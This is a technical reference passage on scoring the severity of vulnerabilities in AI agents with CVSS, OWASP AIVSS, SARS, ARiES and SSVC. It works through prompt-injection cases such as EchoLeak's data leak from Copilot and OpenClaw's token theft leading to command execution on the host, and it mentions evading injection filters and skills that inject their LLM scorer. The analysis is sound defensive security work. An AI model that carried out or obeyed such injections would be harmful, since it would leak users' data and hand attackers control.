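FIRST, the American non-profit that owns CVSS, defines the version 3.1 base score using eight metrics. Each metric value has a fixed number, except for the values of Scope, which determine the formula used.

| Metric | What the analyst decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack Vector (AV) | From how far away an attacker can reach the flaw | Network 0.85, Adjacent 0.62, Local 0.55, Physical 0.2 |
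| Attack Complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control | Low 0.77, High 0.44 |
| Privileges Required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, Low 0.62, High 0.27 (Low 0.68 and High 0.5 if scope changes) |
| User Interaction (UI) | Whether another person has to do something | None 0.85, Required 0.62 |
| Scope (S) | Whether the damage reaches resources under a different security authority | Unchanged, Changed |
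| Confidentiality, Integrity, Availability (C, I, A) | How much of each the victim loses | High 0.56, Low 0.22, None 0 |

A security authority is whatever defines and enforces access to a set of resources, such as an application, an operating system or a sandbox. The calculation has four steps:

1. Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
2. Impact sub-score (ISS) = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
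3. Impact = 6.42 × ISS if scope is unchanged, or 7.52 × (ISS − 0.029) − 3.25 × (ISS − 0.02)¹⁵ if it changes
4. Base score = Impact + Exploitability, multiplied by 1.08 if scope changes, capped at 10 and rounded up to one decimal place. If Impact is zero or less, the score is 0.

FIRST's committee assigned metric values and severity levels to real vulnerabilities, and the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche then helped adjust the CVSS formula until it roughly reproduced those levels. The formula's constants therefore reflect the committee's judgments and don't measure anything like the probability of an attack. The committee accepted errors of up to half a point, so in FIRST's own example, a combination of metric values that should count as high may score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3.

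### What version 4.0 changed

FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0* (2023) splits several of the old choices.

**Attack Requirements** is a new base metric for conditions that arise from how a system is deployed or runs, such as a race condition that the attacker has to win. Attack Complexity now covers only security measures that the attacker has to get around.

**User Interaction** has three values instead of two. Passive means limited, involuntary interaction, such as viewing a website that an attacker has altered. Active means a specific, conscious action, such as accepting a security warning.

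**Separate impacts** replace Scope. The analyst rates the loss of confidentiality, integrity and availability once for the vulnerable system and once for any other systems the attack affects, called subsequent systems.

The six supplemental metrics add information without changing the score. They cover human safety, whether attackers can automate the attack, how the system recovers, how much an attacker gains from one success, how much effort the response takes and how urgent the vendor considers it. Value Density, the metric for what an attacker gains, suits agents well. FIRST illustrates it by contrasting a single email client with a central email server, and an agent connected to a whole company's files is closer to the server.

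FIRST also replaced the formula with a lookup table. Experts compared 270 groups covering about 15 million combinations of metric values, and the table gives each group a score. A smaller adjustment separates combinations within a group. The result is harder to check by hand, but the published groups still show which choices matter most.

### EchoLeak: 9.3 or 7.5

Microsoft and NVD both scored EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) with CVSS 3.1, but Microsoft gave it 9.3 (critical) and NVD gave it 7.5 (high). Both scores appear in GCVE (2025), a public vulnerability database that reproduces the official CVE record alongside NVD's data.

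The two organisations agree on six of the eight metrics: Network attack vector, Low attack complexity, no privileges required, no user interaction, High confidentiality loss and no availability loss. The first four determine exploitability, so it is the same in both scores: 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887.

NVD chose Unchanged scope and no integrity loss. ISS is then 0.56, and Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595. Impact and Exploitability add up to 7.482, which rounds up to 7.5.

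Microsoft rated Scope as Changed and Integrity impact as Low. The Impact Sub-Score (ISS) is therefore 1 − 0.44 × 0.78 = 0.657, which gives an Impact score of 4.717. Adding the Exploitability score of 3.887 gives 8.604, and multiplying by 1.08 for Changed scope gives 9.293, which rounds up to 9.3.

Changing one choice at a time shows how much each contributes:

| | No integrity loss | Low integrity loss |
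|---|---|---|
| Scope unchanged | 7.5 (NVD) | 8.2 |
| Scope changed | 8.6 | 9.3 (Microsoft) |

Scope accounts for more of the gap, but it takes both choices to make the flaw critical.

The record gives the chosen values without reasons, so the arguments have to come from the specification. Scope could be Unchanged because Microsoft 365's permissions govern both Copilot and the mail and files it reads, or Changed because the flaw is in Copilot while the stolen data belongs to other services. FIRST counts a database as part of an application if only that application uses it, but people also use their mailboxes and files without Copilot. This slightly favours Changed, the value Microsoft chose.

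The integrity value is more debatable. NVD's analysts work from public information, according to a note on NVD's *CVE-2026-25253 Detail* (2026), and the public description mentions only information disclosure, so None is the natural value on that evidence. But FIRST defines integrity as the trustworthiness of information, and an assistant following a stranger's instructions gives less trustworthy answers. Microsoft seems to apply its reading to other flaws too, since STAR Labs' *CVE-2025-59252* (2025) lists the same metric values and the same 9.3 score for another Copilot disclosure flaw.

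CVSS 4.0 would reframe this dispute but not settle it, because an analyst would still have to decide whether the mailbox is part of the vulnerable system or a subsequent one.

### The 8.8 for OpenClaw's token theft

MITRE scored CVE-2026-25253, a flaw that let an attacker steal OpenClaw's gateway token through a malicious link, at 8.8 under CVSS 3.1. The attack works over the network with Low complexity and needs no privileges, but the victim has to open the link. Scope is Unchanged, and the impacts on confidentiality, integrity and availability are all High.

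Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.62 = 2.835. ISS is 1 − 0.44³ = 0.915, so Impact is 5.873. They add up to 8.708, which rounds up to 8.8. GCVE (2026) lists the same sub-scores, rounded to 2.8 and 5.9. If the attack required no click, the flaw would score 9.8.

The three High impact ratings depend on events that the one-sentence description leaves out. An analyst who counted only the loss of the token would record High confidentiality loss and no integrity or availability loss, for a score of 6.5. FIRST asks analysts to score a reasonable final outcome that they are confident an attacker can achieve. The published exploit goes on to run a command on the host, so 8.8 is the better score.

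Analysts can also disagree about Scope. The exploit moved commands from the container to the host, and FIRST names a sandbox as an example of a security authority. That supports rating Scope as Changed, which would give a score of 9.6. Unchanged is also reasonable because the gateway already had the authority to run commands on the host. An analyst can therefore map the exploit to Escape to Host (T1611) in ATT&CK and still rate Scope as Unchanged in CVSS.

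### User interaction

Asking an agent to read a page should count as user interaction if the attack can't succeed until someone asks. CVSS 3.1 sets User Interaction to Required when a user has to take some action first. By that rule, EchoLeak also needs interaction, because the attack can't succeed until the victim asks Copilot a question. Changing the metric to Required would lower Microsoft's score to 8.2 and NVD's to 6.5.

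Both organisations chose None, which is defensible. The victim never has to open the attacker's email, and someone who uses Copilot every day will eventually ask a suitable question. CISA apparently didn't see the need for that question as a great obstacle either, since it marked EchoLeak as automatable, but not the OpenClaw flaw, which needs a click.

Passive interaction in version 4.0 fits EchoLeak better than either of the old values. Someone who asks a routine question is in much the same position as someone who visits an altered website. The new values also separate cases that version 3.1 treats alike:

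- An agent that reads incoming mail on its own needs no user interaction.
- An agent that reads a malicious page because its user asked for a summary needs Passive interaction.
- An agent that runs a harmful command only after its user clicks "allow" needs Active interaction.

In both versions, FIRST says that a "user-initiated process" can count as the participating user, which is still hard to apply to agents. An analyst could count an agent that someone started last month and then forgot, even though analysts don't treat an administrator starting a web server as interaction. It is more useful to ask whether anyone has to act after the attacker has planted the text.

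### Privileges and attack vector

The Privileges Required metric covers the privileges an attacker needs before the attack. The agent's own privileges belong under impact, because they determine what the attacker can reach through the agent. An agent's administrator rights don't make the attack harder, so they are never a reason to score Privileges Required as High.

In the bug-report attack from the start of this reference, the stranger may need an account on the bug tracker. According to CVSS 4.0, an account anyone can create generally doesn't count as a privilege requirement, so None is right. If only employees can write to the page the agent reads, Low is more reasonable. With NVD's other choices for EchoLeak, Low would again give a score of 6.5.

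The impact score may also be lower for an inside attacker, because FIRST counts only the increase in access. An employee who uses the agent to read files they could already open causes no loss of confidentiality. If the agent opens personnel files that the employee could not, the loss may be High.

Attack Vector is uncertain when a coding agent reads a malicious file on a developer's machine. The file may have come from the internet, which suggests Network, but CVSS 4.0 assigns Local to attacks that trick someone into opening a malicious document, and a poisoned rule file in a project is similar. Local suits a file that the developer has to download and open, while Network suits a page that the agent fetches itself. For a flaw that needs user interaction and gives the attacker full control, CVSS 3.1 produces 8.8 with Network and 7.8 with Local.

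### Attacks that work only some of the time

A prompt injection may succeed on one attempt and fail on the next because the same model can respond differently to the same text, whereas a conventional exploit often works every time against an unpatched system.

In CVSS 3.1, an analyst can defend either value of Attack Complexity. Low means the attacker can expect repeatable success. High means success depends on conditions beyond the attacker's control, which describes the model's varying responses quite well. With High complexity, EchoLeak's score of 7.5 would fall to 5.9, and its score of 9.3 to 7.5.

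If an attacker can easily retry an attack, that is a good reason to rate its Attack Complexity as Low. Suppose an injected email works one time in five. If the tries are independent, an attacker who sends 20 has about a 99% chance of at least one success. The chance is lower if a failed attempt alerts the victim, or if the model tends to refuse the same text every time.

Version 4.0 is clearer. FIRST now says that Attack Complexity doesn't depend on the number of attempts. Attack Requirements covers attacks that may need several launches because the attacker doesn't fully control the conditions. Its example is a race condition, but a model's variability is a reasonable match. If the attacker also has to word the text to get past an injection filter, Attack Complexity should be High, since the filter is a security measure.

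The distinction between Attack Complexity and Attack Requirements has a limited effect on the score, because FIRST puts a flaw in the same severity level for this part of the score whether it has High complexity, special requirements or both. Neither version of CVSS records how often an attack succeeds, so an injection that works nine times in ten can get the same values as one that works once in a hundred.

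CVSS 3.1 reflected reliability in its optional Exploit Code Maturity metric, which separated exploits that work in every situation from those that work in most or only some. The metric lowered the score by at most 6% if an exploit existed. The corresponding metric in version 4.0 covers only whether a public exploit exists and whether anyone has reported attacks.

### Impact that depends on the connected tools

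An injection does only as much damage as the agent's tools allow. Suppose a flaw lets anyone on the internet inject text into an agent, with Low complexity, no privileges, no user interaction and Unchanged scope. Its version 3.1 score depends on what the agent can do:

| What the agent can do | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Only answer questions, so the attacker can distort an answer | Low integrity | 5.3 |
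| Read confidential files and send messages outside the company | High confidentiality | 7.5 |
| Run any command on the company's server | High for all three | 9.8 |

FIRST tells analysts to assume the reasonable worst case across deployments. If an attack needs a particular configuration, they should score the product as if it had that configuration. For a general-purpose agent that supports a shell, this suggests a score of 9.8 even if most customers never connect one.

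The rule is workable for products with a fixed set of tools, but it is harder to apply when customers can connect almost anything, including software the agent's vendor has never seen. A vendor could argue that a connection to a payment system is too unusual to count as reasonable, and a bank that has made the connection would disagree. The advisory should therefore name the tools its score assumes.

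Some harm doesn't fit the three types of loss that CVSS scores, which are confidentiality, integrity and availability. FIRST places monetary losses outside CVSS, so a hijacked agent that pays a false invoice for €50 can get the same score as one that pays €5 million. Version 4.0 adds that integrity also suffers when users can plausibly deny critical actions because the logs are poor. This applies to an agent that acts under its user's name and leaves no record of its own.

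### Model updates

A CVSS base score is supposed to stay constant over time, but an agent's behaviour can change when its vendor replaces the model. An injection that worked in most tests before the change might fail in nearly all of them afterwards, even if the harness stays the same.

For hosted products, the record may not show which version the score describes. The EchoLeak record lists Copilot as an exclusively hosted service and has a dash for the version number. Customers could not install a fix or choose to keep the old model. OpenClaw users choose their own model, so an attack may be more likely to succeed against one user than another, even if both have the same version of the product.

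The CVSS 4.0 user guide includes guidance on multiple base scores (FIRST, 2023). A vendor could use this approach to score a flaw separately for each model, but the scores would soon be out of date. They would also often be identical, because the metrics are too coarse to reflect most changes in an attack's success rate.

It is usually better to keep the score when the model changes, and to record the model, the test date and the number of successful attempts beside it. The flaw may remain even if a new model resists the known attack text, since an attacker can try different wording. If a change to the harness takes away the dangerous tool, that version of the product deserves a new assessment, because the change removes the impact whatever the model does.

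### Three flaws, one attack

CVSS scores one vulnerability at a time, which can hide the danger of several smaller flaws that work together. Suwansathit and colleagues give the example of three flaws in OpenClaw's gateway that they describe as Moderate or High on their own.

In the chain described earlier, two flaws in how the harness handled addresses expose its access token, and a third lets an attacker with that token rewrite the list of approved commands. Suwansathit and colleagues call this unauthenticated remote code execution because the attacker starts without a login and gets access by stealing the token.

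NVD's *CVE-2026-26322 Detail*, which covers the version of the address flaw in the agent's tools, says that an attacker must be able to invoke those tools. In typical installations, only authenticated operators and trusted automation can. An attacker without a login therefore needs another way to invoke them, such as a prompt injection that makes the agent issue the call.

The individual ratings are also hard to trace. Suwansathit and colleagues cite only two advisories for the three flaws. According to GitLab, one of those advisories belongs to CVE-2026-25253, the malicious-link flaw scored at 8.8. GitLab's *CVE-2026-26322* (2026) links the code change they cite for the first step to a different advisory. The code they show makes the chain plausible, but the chain is poor evidence for exact scores.

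An attack that chains two flaws can score higher than either flaw alone. For example, under CVSS 3.1, a flaw that lets a logged-in user learn a little about the internal network scores 4.3, and a flaw that gives full control but requires administrator rights scores 7.2. If the first flaw also leaks an administrator's token, and an injection lets an attacker without an account trigger it with no help from a user, the complete attack scores 9.8. It scores higher than the second flaw alone because the attacker no longer needs to start with administrator rights.

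An analyst can score a chain of vulnerabilities as a single attack, using the access needed for the first step and the damage from the last. The report should also keep the separate scores, because fixing any one vulnerability may stop the attack. Scoring chains matters more for agents, because one tool call can pass through the model, the gateway and the command checks before anything runs.

### SkillVetBench's low averages

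*SkillVetBench* (Hossain, Puppala and colleagues, 2026) has the best-known numbers for the claim that CVSS underrates attacks on agents. It applies both CVSS 4.0 and its own score to 78 malicious and 22 harmless agent skills.

| Category | Average CVSS score |
|---|---|
| Memory poisoning | 4.54 |
| Command injection | 4.16 |
| Privilege abuse | 4.08 |
| Prompt injection | 3.57 |
| Unsafe file operations | 2.62 |
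| Supply chain | 2.30 |
| Data exposure | 1.84 |
| No issue | 0.00 |

Prompt injection and data exposure both have average CVSS scores in the low range. Hossain and colleagues say this is because CVSS has no metric for how easily text can redirect an agent or how much worse an attack becomes when skills are combined.

The explanation is reasonable, but the scores are weak evidence for it. A language model, not a security analyst, chose the metric values by reading each skill's text and code without running anything. FIRST's standard function then calculated the scores. The instructions fixed Attack Vector at Network and Attack Complexity at Low, which are the most severe values for those metrics, so these settings can't explain the low averages.

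The language model that Hossain and colleagues used also had to choose a value for exploit maturity, a threat metric that lowers the score of a skill with no known attacks. They call their results base scores, but under FIRST's naming rules a score that uses a threat metric is a CVSS-BT score, which isn't directly comparable with a vendor's base score.

Zeros probably lower the averages too. On the project's public leaderboard, only 536 of 1,299 evaluations had a CVSS score above zero, and 164 of those were high or critical. An average of 1.84 could come from many skills that scored zero and a few that scored high.

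The choice of language model also seems to affect scores a great deal. Average scores on the leaderboard ranged from 0.52 with Mixtral-8x7B to 3.35 with Llama-3.1-70B. The models evaluated different numbers of skills, so differences between the skills may explain part of this range. One skill for controlling the Windows desktop received a 10.0, with exploit maturity set to "Attacked". Hossain and colleagues take "Attacked" to mean confirmed exploitation, which a model can't establish by reading a file.

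More fundamentally, CVSS rates a flaw that an attacker can exploit in a product, but a malicious skill is the attacker's own software, so it makes little sense to ask what privileges an attacker needs to exploit it. CVSS can give high scores to prompt injection flaws in real products, such as EchoLeak, which received 7.5 and 9.3.

### Severity and risk

Defenders of CVSS usually argue that critics use the base score for something it was never meant to do. Like NVD, Spain's national cybersecurity institute (INCIBE) stresses in *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities* that CVSS measures severity, not risk. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* strongly recommends adding threat and environmental metrics to the base score.

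These metrics can change the score considerably. The OpenClaw flaw has a base score of 8.8, a public proof of concept and an official fix. On an empty test machine, the owner can set the importance of confidentiality, integrity and availability to Low, which gives a version 3.1 score of 6.2. On a machine with access to the payroll, the owner would set all three to High and get 7.9.

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) separately estimates the probability that attackers will exploit a vulnerability within 30 days. GCVE lists 24% for the OpenClaw flaw in October 2026 and 7% for EchoLeak in November, though EchoLeak ranks higher by Microsoft's and MITRE's base scores. Even 7% seems a little high, since Microsoft has already fixed EchoLeak on its own servers.

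The defence mostly resolves the complaint about connected tools. A vendor can publish the worst case, and a customer whose agent has no shell can lower the impact score. But the customer has to know which tools the agent has, and rescore the flaw when someone connects a new one. The disputes over privileges and user interaction also mostly disappear if analysts follow version 4.0 closely, but analysts don't always use it. The published scores for both EchoLeak and the OpenClaw flaw use version 3.1.

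Four difficulties remain:

- **Disagreement about the base metrics.** Adjustments start from the base score and carry its disputes along. Microsoft's own temporal values for EchoLeak, an unproven exploit and an official fix, turn 9.3 into 8.1. Applied to NVD's 7.5, they give 6.5. A customer can override the disputed choices, but then has to do the analysis that the published score was supposed to provide.
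- **Success rates.** Threat metrics record whether an exploit exists, and environmental metrics record local protections. Neither records how often a model obeys the attacker's text.
- **Chains.** Adjusting three scores for a company's circumstances still produces three scores. Someone has to notice that the flaws fit together.
- **Model updates.** A customer can reassess a flaw after an update, but only if the vendor announces the change or the customer keeps testing.

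Disagreement between analysts is the problem least specific to agents, since they had to interpret scope for conventional software too. It also affects newer systems that start from a CVSS score, such as OWASP's AIVSS. For prompt injection, the most serious gap is the lack of a metric for success rates, because these can vary widely between products that run the same model, as they did in the experiment with Cursor and GitHub Copilot. Until such a metric exists, the success rate (for example, "worked in 12 of 50 attempts") belongs next to the score, along with the model's version and the connected tools.

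## Do the scoring systems made for agents do better?

Scoring systems made for agents record things that CVSS leaves out, such as an agent's memory and how far it acts without approval, but there is little evidence that their scores rank flaws better. OWASP's AIVSS (Agentic AI Vulnerability Scoring System) is the closest to a replacement for CVSS. SkillVetBench's score rates agent skills and Anthropic's ARiES rates attackers, so they measure different things. Some organisations use a decision tree or a few severity classes instead of a number.

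### How AIVSS calculates a score

The project released AIVSS version 0.8 on 19 March 2026, according to its leader, Huang (2026), in *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System*. In mid-2026, the security company Spektion still listed the version as 0.8.

OWASP argues that an agent multiplies the harm of an ordinary flaw. Its example is SQL injection, in which an attacker slips commands into a database query. OWASP considers this flaw dangerous in a passive reporting tool but catastrophic in an agent that can read the database, interpret the results and email them to a competitor.

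An assessor rates ten factors as 0, 0.5 or 1:

| Factor | Scores 0 | Scores 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | A person approves every action | The agent acts alone in production or critical systems |
| Tools | None, or read-only | Broad and powerful, such as control of cloud services |
| Language | Only structured inputs control the agent | Prompts directly drive its plans and tool calls |
| Context | The agent ignores its surroundings | Broad information about them drives its decisions |
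| Non-determinism | The same input gives the same action | Behaviour varies widely, with weak guardrails |
| Opacity | Logs trace every decision | Nobody can trace why the agent acted |
| Persistence | No memory | Long-term memory across sessions |
| Identity | One fixed account | The agent can take on other roles while running |
| Multi-agent | It works alone | It takes part in complex coordination with other agents |
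| Self-modification | Fixed configuration | It can alter its tools or generate and run code |

The assessor adds up the ten ratings and calculates the score in two steps:

1. Uplift = (10 − CVSS base score) × (factor sum ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
2. AIVSS score = (CVSS base score + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if a proof of concept exists and 0.5 if nobody has reported an exploit. OWASP makes 0.97 the default because many attacks on agents are plain text and AI can quickly turn a description into a working exploit. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak or no mitigations, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones. The designers agreed on 0.67 as a provisional value and plan to adjust it once organisations report how well mitigations work.

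The base score has to come from CVSS 4.0, so someone would have to rescore EchoLeak and the OpenClaw token theft before using AIVSS.

A coding agent with access to production systems could easily have a factor sum of 7. It might get full marks for autonomy, tools, language, context, non-determinism and self-modification, and half marks for opacity and persistence. With the default threat multiplier, three cases work out as follows:

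| Flaw | Base score | Uplift | Mitigation factor | AIVSS score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severe | 8.8 | 1.2 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 0.81 | 1 | 9.6 |
| Minor | 3.0 | 7 × 0.7 × 0.97 = 4.75 | 1 | 7.8 |
| Severe, with strong mitigations | 8.8 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 6.4 |

### Small flaws gain the most

For this agent without mitigations, the formula reduces to 6.79 + 0.321 × the base score. Every flaw therefore scores about 7 or higher, and the gap between any two flaws' scores shrinks by about two thirds. A base score of 0.5 is enough for a High rating, and 6.8 is enough for Critical. Base scores of 7.5 and 9.3, the two published for EchoLeak, would become 9.2 and 9.8, both Critical.

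OWASP intends the uplift to raise the scores of small flaws substantially. It says that a low base score with a large uplift means the deployment is the main risk, so the owner should restrict the agent's tools, memory or autonomy. This is good advice for prompt injection, which no patch reliably stops. But OWASP also says that patching without restricting the agent "will not materially reduce AIVSS risk", which is wrong for ordinary flaws, because a complete patch leaves nothing to score. The formula would still give the coding agent 6.8 with a base score of 0.

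Restricting the agent also barely lowers the score of a severe flaw. If the owner cuts the factor sum from 7 to 3, the minor flaw's score drops from 7.8 to 5.0, but the severe flaw's score drops only from 9.6 to 9.1.

OWASP's ten worked examples show the same compression. Their base scores range from 2.1 to 9.4, with three in the Critical band, while their AIVSS scores range from 7.1 to 10.0, with seven Critical and three High. Only one pair changes places, although OWASP says the uplift can significantly reshuffle the order of findings. The flaws in that pair have base scores of 7.4 and 7.1 and AIVSS scores of 9.3 and 9.4. If every flaw in an agent has the same factor sum, threat multiplier and mitigation factor, the order can't change.

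AIVSS uses the same severity bands as CVSS, although OWASP says the scores are not directly comparable. If a company that promises to fix all High flaws within a week used AIVSS scores, it would have to fix nearly every flaw in its coding agent by that deadline.

The mitigation factor lowers scores just as bluntly. A flaw with strong mitigations can score at most 6.7, so it can't be rated High, and a flaw with partial mitigations can't be rated Critical. OWASP describes the CVSS score as a floor for the risk, but strong mitigations lower the severe flaw's score from 8.8 to 6.4, below that of a minor flaw with no mitigations. A single judgement about mitigations can therefore outweigh a difference of nearly six points in the base score.

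### Arithmetic on ranks

CVSS scores and the ten factor ratings are ordinal, so they rank things without measuring the distance between them. OWASP warns that the step from 5 to 6 in AIVSS is not the same as the step from 9 to 10. It tells assessors not to average scores and to treat all scores within a severity band as equal.

The same objection applies to the formula's inputs. The formula subtracts an ordinal score from 10, then multiplies the result by a sum of ordinal ratings. The sum treats half a point for memory as equal to half a point for opacity, but OWASP gives no evidence that they add equal danger.

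Using bands doesn't remove the problem, because one rating can move a flaw into a different band. In OWASP's example of goal manipulation, an attacker gradually changes an online assistant's goals. The base score is 2.1 and the AIVSS score is 7.1, just inside High. The example gives full marks for self-modification because the assistant updates its own goals, but OWASP's rubric reserves full marks for agents that alter their tools or control flow, or generate and run code. With half marks, the score would be 6.7, which is Medium.

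A more basic fault of the non-determinism factor is that it doesn't measure how often an attack succeeds. CVSS doesn't either, although OWASP recognises that an attack on an agent may work only some of the time. The factor instead raises the score as the agent's behaviour becomes more variable, so an injection that works once in a hundred attempts on an erratic agent can score higher than one that works every time on a predictable agent.

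### Traits of the agent or of the flaw?

Most of the factors describe the agent rather than the flaw. For example, an agent has long-term memory whether the flaw is in its memory, its login page or its sandbox. On this reading, the ten ratings are the same for every flaw in the agent, so they can't help a team choose which to repair first.

OWASP's examples often rate the attack instead. For a compromised software library, language gets 0 because the attack is in code. In an example about a deepfake used to extort a chief executive, several factors describe the attacker's own agent. Rating the attack does distinguish between flaws, but it also counts some things twice:

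- An agent keeps an administrator's credentials from an earlier session. The retained credentials are the flaw, and they also earn full marks for persistence.
- A programming error leaves gaps in an agent's logs. The missing logs are the flaw, and they also earn full marks for opacity.
- OWASP tells assessors to include every system the agent can reach when they rate CVSS's impact on subsequent systems. The tools and multi-agent factors then count much of that reach again.

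Opacity gets full marks in all ten examples, so it never separates one from another.

The factors are more useful as a description of the agent that a team writes once and keeps beside each flaw's CVSS score. A team can see what to restrict from "Base score 3.0; long-term memory; runs commands without approval", but would have to look up the ratings behind the resulting AIVSS score of 7.8 to learn the same thing.

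### Do different raters agree?

The best evidence on AIVSS comes from a study of the Agent Payments Protocol, a standard for payments made by AI agents. In *Beyond the Mandate* (2026), one rater scored the threats, and then eight people from universities and industry did the same. After two practice examples, the eight chose values for the 11 CVSS 4.0 base metrics and the ten agent factors, and the researchers calculated the severity bands. The band matched the first rater's in 111 of 120 ratings (92.5%). Pairs of raters reached the same band 92.3% of the time (95% confidence interval: 84.6% to 98.0%).

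This agreement is higher than the disputes over CVSS would suggest, but the compressed scale probably explains part of it. For the coding agent above, two raters whose CVSS metrics scored 1.0 and 6.5 would both arrive at High. The 92.3% is also not corrected for chance, which matters if most threats fall into one or two bands. And the raters didn't choose a mitigation factor, which can lower a score by up to a third.

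*A Deterministic and Auditable AI Security Risk Assessment Framework* (2026), which presents a method with rules aligned to ATLAS, suggests that mitigations are harder to rate consistently. Two assessors rated the strength of security controls from 0 to 3 in 30 cases. Their ratings matched exactly in 60% of cases and were within one level of each other in 96.7%. They mostly disagreed when documentation described a control but no file showed that it was enforced, such as a vulnerability scan that developers could skip.

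Changing the mitigation rating by one level changes an AIVSS score a lot. The severe flaw scores 6.4 if an assessor considers the mitigations strong and 8.0 if the assessor considers them partial. OWASP reserves the strong rating for mitigations that somebody has tested and that the system enforces consistently, which should help, but assessors can still disagree about what counts as tested.

OWASP also reports a December 2025 survey of its contributors, which it calls an external validation signal. The contributors ranked ten types of risk but weren't asked to use the formula. Their average ranks differed by at most 31% of the possible range. They ranked goal manipulation among the three most severe risks, but it has the lowest score of the ten worked examples. They ranked cascading failures near the bottom, but that example scores 9.4. Each example is a single scenario, so these mismatches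 don't refute the formula, but the survey doesn't support it either.

### SkillVetBench's score for skills

Hossain and colleagues designed the Skill Agentic Risk Score (SARS) for agent skills. It rates five things from 0 to 3:

- **Instruction fidelity risk (IFR):** how easily a user's text can change what the skill does
- **Data gravity (DG):** how sensitive the data is
- **Action irreversibility (AI):** whether anyone can undo the skill's actions
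- **Blast radius (BR):** how many people or systems the harm could reach
- **Chain amplification (CA):** how much more dangerous the skill becomes in combination with others

The formula is SARS = (2 × IFR + 1.5 × DG + 1.5 × AI + 2 × BR + 2 × CA) ÷ 2.7, which ranges from 0 to 10. Hossain and colleagues chose the weights by judgement. They gave less weight to data (DG) and irreversibility (AI) because these overlap with CVSS's impact metrics. Blast radius (BR) also overlaps with CVSS, because a companion paper, *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026), adapts it from how vulnerability scores treat harm that spreads to other systems.

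The worked example is a skill that searches a user's mailbox and deletes matching messages. It gets 3 for IFR because the user's text goes straight into the instruction, 2 for private data, 3 for permanent deletion, 1 because the harm stays in one mailbox, and 2 because other skills could build on it. The final score is 19.5 ÷ 2.7 = 7.2, which is High.

The mailbox cleaner isn't malicious. Applying the formula to the published averages gives every category of malicious skill in the study a score between 5.1 and 6.6, which is Medium and lower than the mailbox cleaner's score. SARS measures what a skill could do if something went wrong, which is useful to know before installing it, but the score shouldn't be used to decide which skills to ban.

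The language model that chose the CVSS values also assigns all five ratings. A fixed prompt gives it the rubric and the skill's contents, so a malicious skill can include text addressed to the model, which is prompt injection against the scorer. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge this risk.

According to the SARS paper, the judging model made no mistakes on 100 labelled skills, but one of the paper's tables gives a precision of 96%, which would mean about three false alarms. The test covers the model's verdict (benign, suspicious or malicious), not the SARS score. The paper doesn't compare its ratings with human experts' ratings or with harm that skills later caused.

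The ratings also depend heavily on the model that assigns them. On the labelled skills, the average SARS score was 1.74 with Mixtral-8x7B and 5.57 with a small Llama model, and the share of skills flagged as vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95% across four judges. Changing the weights has much less effect. With equal weights, the average for memory poisoning moves only from 6.65 to 6.59, so the source of the ratings seems a bigger concern than the formula.

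### Why ARiES adds its components

ARiES, the AI Risk Enablement Score, rates people who misuse Claude, from 0 to 100. Guru and colleagues add up three components:

| Component | Points | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Threat | 0 to 35 | Clear intent, technical skill, intelligence about the person, attempts to avoid detection |
| Vulnerability | 0 to 35 | How far the model could help with the harm, and through which interface |
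| Impact | 0 to 30 | Actual or potential consequences, from automatic classifiers and investigators |

"Vulnerability" here refers to the model's contribution, not to a flaw in software. ARiES therefore can't say whether a company should patch its agent.

Traditional risk formulas multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, because an attack that lacks any one of them should fail. Guru and colleagues add them instead, so that a missing component doesn't hide the other two. In one of their examples, an inexperienced user accidentally produces an exploit that can spread by itself while experimenting with a coding agent. Multiplication would give a risk of zero because there is no malicious intent, but Anthropic still wants to know that its model helped make the exploit. Their other example is someone who has built working malware with Claude but has no known victim yet.

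This is a sensible choice for deciding which accounts investigators should look at, but as Guru and colleagues say, the score doesn't predict whether an attack will succeed. Addition can also give very different cases the same total, so an investigator who sees only the total can't tell them apart. For example, a user with no bad intent and full points for the other two components gets 65, and so does someone with full points for threat, 30 for vulnerability and none for impact. The first case may call for better safeguards, while the second may call for a ban and a report to the authorities.

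Claude itself grades each person's technical skill from their prompts and tool use. To check how much these grades matter, Guru and colleagues removed them from the score. The top six accounts kept their order, and the ranking of all 832 barely changed (a rank correlation of 0.96), so the ranking depends little on the skill grades. But the check only compares ARiES with a version of itself, so it can't show that the ranking matches real danger.

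### Decisions and classes instead of numbers

Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC) replaces the score with a decision tree. In CISA's version, analysts consider factors including whether attackers are already exploiting the flaw, whether they could automate the attack, how much control they would gain and how much the affected system matters to the organisation's mission and the public. The result is one of four decisions: Track, Track*, Attend or Act. Track and Track* leave the flaw in the normal update cycle, with closer monitoring for Track*, while Attend and Act call for faster action and management's attention.

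The tree uses no arithmetic, so analysts don't have to treat ranks as measurements. It also suits agents because the same flaw can lead to different decisions for an agent on an empty test machine and one that runs the payroll. But whoever designs the tree still has to judge which answers should lead to which decision, and a company with 200 flaws under Attend needs another way to order them.

A vulnerability's priority depends a great deal on which scoring system a team uses. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (2025) used Cohen's kappa to compare how several systems classified the same vulnerabilities. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. It ranged from −0.01 to 0.01 when CVSS was compared with each of the others (SSVC, EPSS and Microsoft's Exploitability Index). The systems measure different things, so this doesn't show which is right.

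OWASP is also working on an SSVC approach to use alongside AIVSS scores. CERT/CC, a vulnerability coordination centre at Carnegie Mellon University, has a draft decision table for AIVSS that includes an "Agentic Impact Level". Its top level covers threats to an organisation's survival, public safety or critical infrastructure. An owner can discuss these consequences without first deciding whether a half-autonomous agent should score 0.5.

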